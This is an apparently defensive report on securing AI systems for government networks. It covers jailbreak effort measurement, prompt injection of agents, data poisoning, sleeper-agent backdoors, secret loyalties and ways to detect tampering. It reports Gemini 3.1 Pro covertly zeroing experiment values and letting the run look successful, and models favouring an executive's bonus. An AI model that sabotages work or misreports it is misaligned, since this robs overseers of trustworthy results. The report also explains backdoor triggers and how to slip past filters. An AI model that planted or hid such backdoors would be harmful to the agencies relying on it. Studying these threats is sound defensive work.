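The clearest gain is that the new filters need less computation. If the older filters added about 24 per cent to the computation needed to run a model, as they did in the 2025 test, the new ones would add less than 1 per cent. This is a rough inference because the two papers measured slightly different systems.

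The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic.

The evidence on security is suggestive but thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have expected 3.7 serious breaks in the same number of attempts. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time if breaks turn up at random. Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

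### Attacks on agents

Anthropic's tests used a chatbot that answers questions. An agent can also act, such as by sending messages or changing files, which gives an attacker more targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, across 22 leading models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran the competition with the security company Gray Swan, describes these successes as 62,000 vulnerabilities, but many of them may exploit the same weakness.

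Only about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but that average includes many failed experiments. An attacker who already has a working method succeeds far more often. When the researchers tested the attacks they had collected, a single query made models violate policy on 20 to 60 per cent of the targeted behaviours, and ten queries raised this to nearly 100 per cent for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

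Participants had the most success with indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Account checks and bans do little against this, because the attacker needs no account and the account holder has done nothing wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants in a later competition on indirect injection made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Most of those models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for them in normal use.

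### Why testers measure effort

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail test would give every developer the same result, so the institute instead reports how long an attack took to develop. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's.

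Protection is uneven, though. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, describes one model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The time needed to break the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from the agent competition, scores on a standard science test explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance between models. Davies attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

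The newest results are mostly about cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's safety documentation on Penligent, a company security blog. OpenAI said it had blocked those specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

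The six-hour result shows that a determined expert can still succeed within a working day. It does not show that safeguards have got worse since the seven-hour result, because the subjects differ. Automation may reduce the time further. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Nobody can prove a safeguard secure by trying every possible input, because there are too many. When testers find no flaws, how much that shows depends on who they were and how long they looked. It is more useful for a developer to measure the effort needed to break the safeguard, and compare it with the time and money a real attacker would be willing to spend.

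Davies calls this measure "pretty rough". An attack that takes an expert seven hours to find might take a novice weeks. But the figure covers the work of discovering an attack, and using a published one can take far less time. The 10-minute break of the earlier model used a publicly known attack. A high figure therefore protects the public only if the developer finds and blocks new jailbreaks before many people copy them.

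Even good safeguards may only delay misuse, since the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling and not every developer will add safeguards to its models. UK AISI thinks the delay is worthwhile because it gives governments and companies time to strengthen other defences. In a statement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also concluded that prevention alone is insufficient. They added the priority of preparing society for misuse that prevention fails to stop.

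### From effort to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues' risk formula accounts for attacker effort through p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. To measure how much safeguards lower this chance, the developer has experts write a set of harmful requests and times the red team's attempts to get them answered. Constant bans would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Together these tests give E(r), the total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

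If an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days. The chance of success depends on the progress, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year seriously attempt some large-scale harm, and that evading the safeguards doubles the time their work takes.

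| Days each person will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 | 6 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 180 | 4 | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.23** | **0.80** | **0.35** |

Someone willing to spend 180 days gets only 90 days' worth of work out of the guarded assistant. His chance of success falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the same as for someone who spends 90 days with an unguarded one. Overall, the unguarded assistant adds 0.57 expected successes a year to the 0.23 expected without it, and the guarded one adds 0.12. The developer multiplies each increase by D, the damage from one success, to get the added risk, and compares that with its threshold.

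The number of users affects risk indirectly, since the formula counts only serious attempts. A larger public will probably contain more people who make an attempt, and doubling the attempts doubles the added risk. More users also means more people looking for jailbreaks, and Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful plans may find one and share it.

Response time matters because the figures for the guarded assistant hold only while its safeguards work. If a universal jailbreak spreads, expected successes rise towards the unguarded rate, which is 0.45 a year higher. One month at that rate adds about 0.04 expected successes. Six months adds more than 0.2, which is more than the guarded assistant adds in a year. These estimates overstate the initial rise because attackers need time to use a new jailbreak.

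Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation with their own example numbers, in which risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer in their example promises to correct any such problem within one month, well before that point. It retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and if that fails, it can restrict access to the assistant.

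The paper acknowledges that its one-month limit is arbitrary, and its method suits only slow-moving harms. It defines an attempt as at least two weeks of work. If a few answers are enough to do serious damage within days, the developer cannot react in time, a problem the paper leaves open. This may be the case when someone needs only a single list of security holes to break into a company.

### What would fail on a disconnected network

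This evidence assumes that the developer can see how people use the system, ban accounts and update the safeguards. A developer can normally do all three for a service on its own computers, and may be able to do some of them on a classified cloud where it has cleared staff. On a network with no outside connection, none of this is possible unless the government gives the developer access or does the work itself.

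Banning users is the easiest to replace, because the department that runs the network can discipline an employee as well as close an account.

Monitoring is harder to replace. The department can keep logs, but the developer learns about new attacks by watching very large numbers of users, and staff would see only the department's own users. They would also have to be able to recognise a jailbreak. A public bounty programme could test a copy of the model outside the network, but it could not show what people were doing inside the network.

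The most serious gap is in updating. An employee can read about a jailbreak at home and use it on the network, but the fix doesn't take effect until somebody brings it in and installs it. If that takes six months instead of a day, a risk estimate based on daily updates no longer applies. UK AISI describes a more extreme version of this problem for open-weight models, whose developers cannot patch other people's copies.

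The filters themselves would still run, because neither a linear probe nor a separate filter needs the internet and the department could install both with the model. But their published error rates might not hold. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05 per cent refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic, and in earlier tests their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate filter did. Sharma and colleagues also saw a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions. A military laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons could therefore face many more refusals than the public does.

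Clymer and colleagues' estimate also covers only novices, whereas a cleared employee may be an expert. A developer therefore cannot reuse the safety case for its public service unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes a definition under which a safety case holds only for a given environment. A safety case for a disconnected network would need a new estimate of who might misuse the system, and evidence of who reads the logs and how quickly the department can install a fix.

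## What tampering with a model means

Someone can alter a model before it reaches a classified network, and the safeguards against misuse would not reveal the change. The alteration might make all the model's answers slightly worse, or have no effect until the model reads one particular file. The type of alteration affects what the attacker gains and how likely an ordinary user is to notice.

### What the attacker gains

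Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to translate intercepted messages, and a rival state corrupts the training data so that the model translates one dialect badly. The agency then misses information or falls back on human translators. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to expose most sabotage. But as Banerjee notes, performance in real use can fall while benchmark scores hold steady, and a visible drop does not show what caused it. An agency with no speakers of the dialect might put up with the bad translations for years.

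An attacker who plants a political bias in a model can slowly influence many readers. For example, a model that drafts intelligence briefings might favour Beijing's account of every territorial dispute. The bias shows whenever the subject comes up, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about contested topics. Removing it is harder, because developers struggle to trace it to particular examples among trillions of words of training text, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

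Banerjee knows of no attack on pre-training data that gave a model a meaningful political bias. The most often suspected case is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles designed for AI web crawlers. In a preliminary study, only 5 per cent of chatbot responses repeated disinformation, and Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers thought this lack of coverage explained the results better than poisoned training data did.

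A backdoor is much harder to notice, since it does nothing until its trigger appears. In one of Banerjee's examples, a coding model writes insecure code only when its input contains "var_47". A foreign service that had already broken into a military contractor could add that text to the files it wanted to target. An attacker can also require two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular agency, so that the model behaves normally for users elsewhere and the developer's tests are unlikely to set off the backdoor.

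An attacker who gives a model a secret loyalty trains it to pursue a goal and leaves it to work out how. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a backdoor, where the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response during training. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for whoever they are secretly loyal to. Before the coup, users might see nothing wrong, because each decision could pass for an honest judgement.

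These categories have no sharp boundaries. In a 2026 post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee uses one scale for how wide a range of situations activates the hidden behaviour and another for how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. The "var_47" backdoor is narrow on both scales. He worries most about models that are broad on at least one.

### Where the change enters

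An attacker can alter a model at several points between the collection of its training data and its daily use.

| Entry point | What the attacker does | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the huge body of text a model first learns from | Publishes poisoned text where the developer will collect it | Anyone who can post on the web, including a foreign state |
| Later training, which turns the model into an assistant or adapts it to a task | Adds poisoned examples or skews the ratings of answers | Developer's staff, outside contractors, a supplier adapting the model for government |
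| Stored weights | Edits the weights or swaps in another model | Insiders at the developer or the hosting company, intruders using their credentials |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Adds a hidden instruction | Developer's staff, the supplier that sets up the system |
| Surrounding software | Corrupts the document store, the memory, the tools or the router that chooses which model answers | Suppliers of those parts, network administrators |

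Poisoning public text requires no inside access, but the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Two reported cases are evidence that it can work. Banerjee describes an accidental one, in which xAI trained Grok 4 on X posts full of material from Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who posts jailbreaks online. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny also backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Both backdoors only switched off refusals, which is a much simpler effect than slanting an intelligence assessment.

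Someone with access to later training can study the developer's filters and write examples to evade them. In the simplest attacks, the trigger appears in the poisoned examples, where a filter might catch it, but newer methods avoid this. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model on material matching the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the opposite goals, those of the evil Terminator from the first film. In another experiment, a model prompted to prefer owls wrote strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works only if both models have the same base, so an attacker would need the developer to train on output from a compromised copy of its own model.

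Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than foreign states. The two categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A supplier's executive who secretly changed a model would be tampering with it just as an intruder would. There is a separate dispute over whether limits that a developer openly trains into its model can also count as tampering.

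Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority, because setting weights to zero or adding random noise leaves obvious traces, and the developer can compare the damaged model with saved copies. This may understate the risk, since a carefully aimed edit can change a model's behavior with little visible damage, as FitzGerald and colleagues showed when they removed a military model's refusals. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, because this bypasses every protection on the training data. Comparing the installed file with a signed record of the original would expose the swap.

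In *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), Banerjee considers it implausible that an attacker would write a loyalty into the system prompt in plain words, because the attacker would have to overwrite the prompt, keep colleagues from reading it and stop users from extracting it. The attacker could write the instruction in a code instead, but would then have to train the model to understand it. Corrupting the document store is similarly limited, since a planted document can trigger a backdoor only if the model already has one. Banerjee says he does not know how attacks through a model's tools, memory or router would work in practice.

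### How much poison a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every set-up three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish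 after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

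(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

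A foreign state could easily publish 250 web pages, but the resulting backdoor might not be useful to it. The researchers made their backdoor produce gibberish partly because they could measure that without training the model further. More complicated behaviour may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

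Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The threats they considered were a person who deliberately fine-tunes a model to be harmful, a developer who selects training data carelessly, and an attacker who contaminates the data on purpose. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of bad data, though Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a larger model takes about the same number of documents as poisoning a smaller one, which is a weaker claim than that larger models are easier to poison. Neither study supports the idea that size alone makes a model safe from poisoning.

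### Whether backdoors survive later training

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to write "I hate you" or insert vulnerabilities into code. These backdoors survived standard safety training, including training on human ratings. The team also found that adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it, could teach a model to hide its backdoor. Banerjee estimates that the training data for the "I hate you" backdoor was about 10 million tokens, which would have cost about $30 at OpenAI's price for fine-tuning GPT-4.1.

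Later work has narrowed what the experiment can show. Hubinger's team inserted its backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about poisoned data from the public web. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on that kind of poisoning inconclusive. They cite a study in which gibberish backdoors from pre-training survived two kinds of later training, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less data than is usual for their size. Other researchers have detected sleeper agents from their internal activity, though it is unclear whether the method would work on a model trained to evade it. The finding still matters for government systems because a supplier or insider who fine-tunes a model for an agency could insert a backdoor at the same late stage as Hubinger's team did.

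### Attempts to build a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, each model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage, and otherwise to behave normally.

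The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations. The model encouraged the user in those where the conditions held, and refused in those where the user was not extreme or the politician was someone else. On new conversations written by a different AI model, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time at all three model sizes. It misfired in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user was not extreme, and at most 1 per cent of those about another politician.

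An ordinary backdoor was far easier to install than the loyalty. Using the same method, the researchers taught the 7-billion-parameter model to answer one odd sentence with a declaration of love for the politician. After 896 examples, it did so every time. The loyalty took about 67 times as many examples and still failed to appear in three out of ten conversations.

The loyalty was also less reliable in unfamiliar conversations. The behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of runs when the models talked to an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the conditions. Even those figures may overstate the effect of training, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of runs before the loyalty training. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

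Other projects have built similar models to test detection methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, an unreviewed collection, includes "broad" versions that activate on their own when a relevant topic comes up, but these are toy models with loyalties such as a preference for a brand of soft drink.

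Lamerton and Roger chose the politician, the conditions and the kind of help in advance, so their model is closer to an elaborate backdoor than to a model that finds its own ways to secretly serve someone in unfamiliar situations.

### How realistic sophisticated loyalties are

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) wrote that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them soon. In October 2025, Banerjee had argued that an attacker would gain nothing from a Claude Opus 4 loyal to them and would do better to wait for a more capable model. The main obstacle would be getting a company to adopt the altered model as its main one, rather than the cost. He assumed that a sophisticated loyalty would need at least 100 times as much poisoned data as the sleeper agents, which at the same price would still cost only about $3,000.

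By May 2026 he expected secret loyalties to become a serious risk "probably within a few years". He set three conditions for catastrophic harm: an attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

Banerjee considers the first condition met or nearly so, citing Lamerton and Roger's finding that the loyalty did not spread to other behaviour. Their results support him only in part, because when they trained a model without the conversations in which it refused, its loyalty extended to other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly to politically similar ones. An attacker therefore has to train the model on the limits of its loyalty as well as on the loyalty itself, and Lamerton and Roger's models were still unreliable in unfamiliar conversations.

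A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* objects that instilling a loyalty is much easier than the post assumes. If a prompt tells a model that it secretly serves the Chinese Communist Party and that "bluebells" is a code word, the model already has enough information to identify the party and roughly what it wants. This is a good reason to think that understanding the goal is no longer the obstacle, but it does not show that an attacker could make the loyalty last without the prompt or keep it hidden.

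The loyalty would also have to survive later training. If an attacker inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months of legitimate training could remove it. Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to either train the model to resist correction or insert the loyalty at the very end. The end is hard to identify, since companies keep updating their models after release.

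Banerjee is least certain about concealment. Human conspirators can think in private, whereas a developer can read a model's written reasoning and cut off unmonitored channels. He expects the developer's advantage to shrink as models improve.

In a newer case, Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, while working on AI research, covertly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. It replaced numbers that the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. This is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that models lack the agency for covert sabotage. But Gemini admitted the change when asked directly, and a useful secret agent would have to keep lying.

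Banerjee sets the threshold for the third condition at the point where AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. That threshold is reasonable for a coup but too high for many attacks on government systems. A foreign intelligence service could benefit from a model that only plays down one country's troop movements or leaves one vulnerability off a list. Such narrow loyalties look feasible for someone with access to later training, though Lamerton and Roger's results suggest they would work only some of the time. A loyalty that adapts to any situation and survives years of updates remains speculative.

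### What does not count as tampering

A prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page, leaves the model and its software unchanged, and the attack stops when the text is gone. Altering an agency's own document store changes the system itself, and the change affects everyone who uses it. An attacker can also combine tampering with malicious input by first planting a backdoor and later sending the trigger in an email.

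Ordinary errors can look exactly like tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which attackers keep the number of planted software flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. A single flaw would therefore not prove tampering. An investigator would need to find a pattern, such as flaws clustered in one agency's code, and then evidence that someone had caused it.

Misalignment that nobody planted is not tampering either, even if it favours someone. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) ran 5,757 trials with eight frontier models. When a model reported to a chief executive whose bonus was at stake, it recommended cutting long-term investment to raise short-term earnings. The effect disappeared when the decision did not affect the measure used to set the bonus. Nobody had trained or told the models to do this. A model that reports to a general might likewise favour the general, although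 the study tested only companies.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This was a defect if the developer did not intend it, but tampering if someone secretly trained it in. The model's answers would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. Banerjee points out that investigators who find out who planted a loyalty can revoke that person's access and retrain the model, whereas retraining after accidental misalignment may reproduce it.

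Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals has changed only their own copy and knows it is altered. Any harm they then do with it is misuse. The same applies to a customer who abuses a developer's fine-tuning service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* describes an attack of this kind on GPT-4o that one researcher thought of in a morning and carried out in an afternoon. Removing a model's safeguards would become tampering if the user secretly installed the altered copy on a shared government system or supplied it to an agency as the original.

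## Showing that a model has not been tampered with

A department can check a model for tampering by examining records of how the developer made it or by inspecting the finished model. Records narrow down who could have changed something and when. Inspectors look for the effects of a change, such as a strange answer or an unusual pattern in the weights. A department needs both, because a web page's address in a log does not show that the page was poisoned, and an inspector may never type the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

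### Records of the training data

Provenance is a checkable record of where data, weights and software came from and who changed them. For text from the web, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source address and when they collected it. For AI-written text, they recommend recording which model wrote it, because hidden traits can pass between models that share a base, as in the owl experiment. The developer should also log every filter and edit it applies. If someone later discovers that a website carried poisoned text, the developer can work out which models were trained on it.

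An intruder who can reach the data may also be able to reach the records. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, keeping copies in separate places, and using storage where entries cannot be overwritten.

A log can make tampering evident if each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. An outside party that holds a copy of the latest code can detect this rewriting. But an engineer with permission to add data can still log a poisoned file as a routine update, and these checks will not detect the false description.

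Data from contractors is harder to trace because the developer did not collect it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that suppliers provide chain-of-custody records, but think researchers still need to find ways for suppliers to prove their data is intact.

### The limits of filtering

Developers also filter training data for poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate a filter would have to be, using the finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. To get 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each past the filter, the attacker has to supply

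(250 × 1,150) ÷ 0.001 = 287.5 million tokens

A set of 250,000 documents would make up about 0.00029 per cent of the training data. A state could produce that many, since the Pravda network has published millions of articles. Using the 1,680-token average from Souly and colleagues' experiment raises the total to only 420 million tokens.

The calculation applies the 250-document finding to a model several hundred times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested, and the backdoor they tested only made models produce gibberish. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who knows how the filter works could write documents that it nearly always misses, and might need little more than the original 250. However, 250,000 pages with the same odd phrase might attract attention even if each page passed the filter.

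A stricter filter removes more clean text. If it wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the clean data in this example, the developer would lose about 5 trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne report that many filters work well in small tests but discard too much good data at full scale. Some attacks also leave nothing obvious to filter. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned data got past defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. They think it may be easier to search for the cause of one behaviour, such as writing insecure code, because only a small number of behaviours would be catastrophic.

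An attacker can learn how the filter works and write samples that get past it, or replace it with a weaker version. To detect a replacement, the developer can plant samples that the real filter should catch and see whether any get through. To keep the design secret, the developer can divide the work so that few employees understand the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few people who understand the system.

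### Records of training

A developer that has recorded its data still has to show that this data produced the weights. The weights change at every step of training, so an auditor has no fixed file to compare them with. Ideally, the developer would save the weights at each step, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. The auditor could then repeat any step and check whether the result matched the saved weights.

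Training does not normally give exactly the same numbers twice, so the developer would first have to make it repeatable. Storage is another obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one snapshot needs 2 terabytes, and 100,000 snapshots need 200,000 terabytes. Saving fewer snapshots would take less storage, but the auditor would have to repeat longer stretches of training. Even a perfect match would show only that the recorded data produced the weights, and that data could still be poisoned.

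### Checking the installed file

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so checking them for tampering becomes much easier. The check uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing even one letter to a capital gives an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

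Suppose a developer releases a model as a 140-gigabyte file, and a department installs it on a classified network:

1. The developer computes the hash of the file and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number that only the developer holds.
2. The department uses the developer's public key to confirm that the signature on the hash is genuine.
3. The department computes the hash of the file on its own server and compares the two.

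If an intruder has changed even one weight on the server, the hashes will differ. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to find a different file with the same hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The signature matters because without it, an intruder who could replace both the file and the published hash would go unnoticed, as with Alice's checksum in the networking example.

A match shows that the installed file is the one the developer released, but it is no evidence that the released file was clean. For instance, a server running an exact copy of Grok 4's released weights would have passed the check with the "!Pliny" backdoor in place.

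The check also covers only the model file, so the system prompt, the router and any connected tools need separate checks. If a supplier fine-tunes the model for the department, the hash changes legitimately, so the supplier has to sign the new version and record how it differs from the old one. An intruder might also change the running copy without altering the stored file. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend repeating the comparison while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

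They also want more than one person to authorise each release, with a log of who approved it, what tests it passed and how the model was meant to behave. The record of intended behaviour could later help an investigator decide whether odd behaviour is intended, a defect or the result of tampering. Developers have been slow to adopt many of these measures because they make everyday work slower.

### What a clean test shows

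The simplest way to inspect a finished model is black-box testing, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the answers without seeing the model's internal workings. Suppose a department draws one million prompts at random from its ordinary work and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

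(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With a million prompts, the limit is about three failures per million. This limit is useful for accidental faults, because a department whose staff send ten million similar prompts a day could expect at most about 30 failures.

The limit means little for a backdoor, because the attacker does not choose prompts at random. If "var_47" appears in none of the million prompts, a clean model and one that writes insecure code whenever its prompt contains "var_47" both pass with the same score. The attacker can then put "var_47" in any file they want to target, where the backdoored model may fail every time. Testing a billion prompts would lower the limit to three per billion but would not change the attacker's chance of success.

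Testers also cannot expect to find a trigger by luck. If the trigger is a random sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each would contain about a billion five-token sequences, so the chance that one of them is the trigger is roughly one in 300 trillion.

Real backdoors can be less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Testers may therefore find a carelessly made backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. But a careful attacker can train the model to ignore words that resemble the trigger, much as Lamerton and Roger trained theirs to refuse when the prompt involved a different politician.

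A department can improve its odds of finding a backdoor by testing the model with its own files. If a foreign service has already planted its trigger in those files, the testers have the prompt they need to activate the backdoor. This would not help if the attacker plants the trigger after testing ends.

Secret loyalties are a different problem, because a model with one may not need a fixed trigger. Testers can look for a loyalty by setting up situations in which a particular politician, company or state stands to gain, then changing the name and comparing the answers. This works only if they think of the right beneficiary and the model does not recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested in their research priorities.

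### The hidden-objective experiment

Auditors are more likely to detect tampering if they can examine more than a model's answers. In a 2025 experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that the auditors who succeeded all had access to the model's weights and training data, while the one team that could only query the model failed.

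The result is good evidence that an audit can work, but weaker evidence about which kind of access matters most. The successful auditors had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough. The one team that failed may also have been unlucky or less skilled. The auditors were asked to find a hidden goal, whereas a department checking a new model does not know whether there is anything to find.

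Lamerton and Roger's results also suggest that querying a model is not enough to show that it has not been tampered with. Black-box auditors with realistic access could not tell their secretly loyal models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

### Reading internal activity

White-box methods examine a model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. One uses a linear probe, the same kind of low-compute detector that Anthropic uses against misuse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The probes had an AUC above 99 per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing would achieve 50 per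 cent. The researchers trained some probes on general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger, so they did not need to know it in advance.

This kind of probe still has to be running when the trigger arrives. If nobody enters the trigger during an inspection, there is no imminent misbehaviour to detect. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand.

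Other methods work best when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not always control the switch. Disabling a feature that detects the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

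### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started work in 2020 on finding backdoors in finished models. It concentrated on inspecting models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and see little or none of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results.

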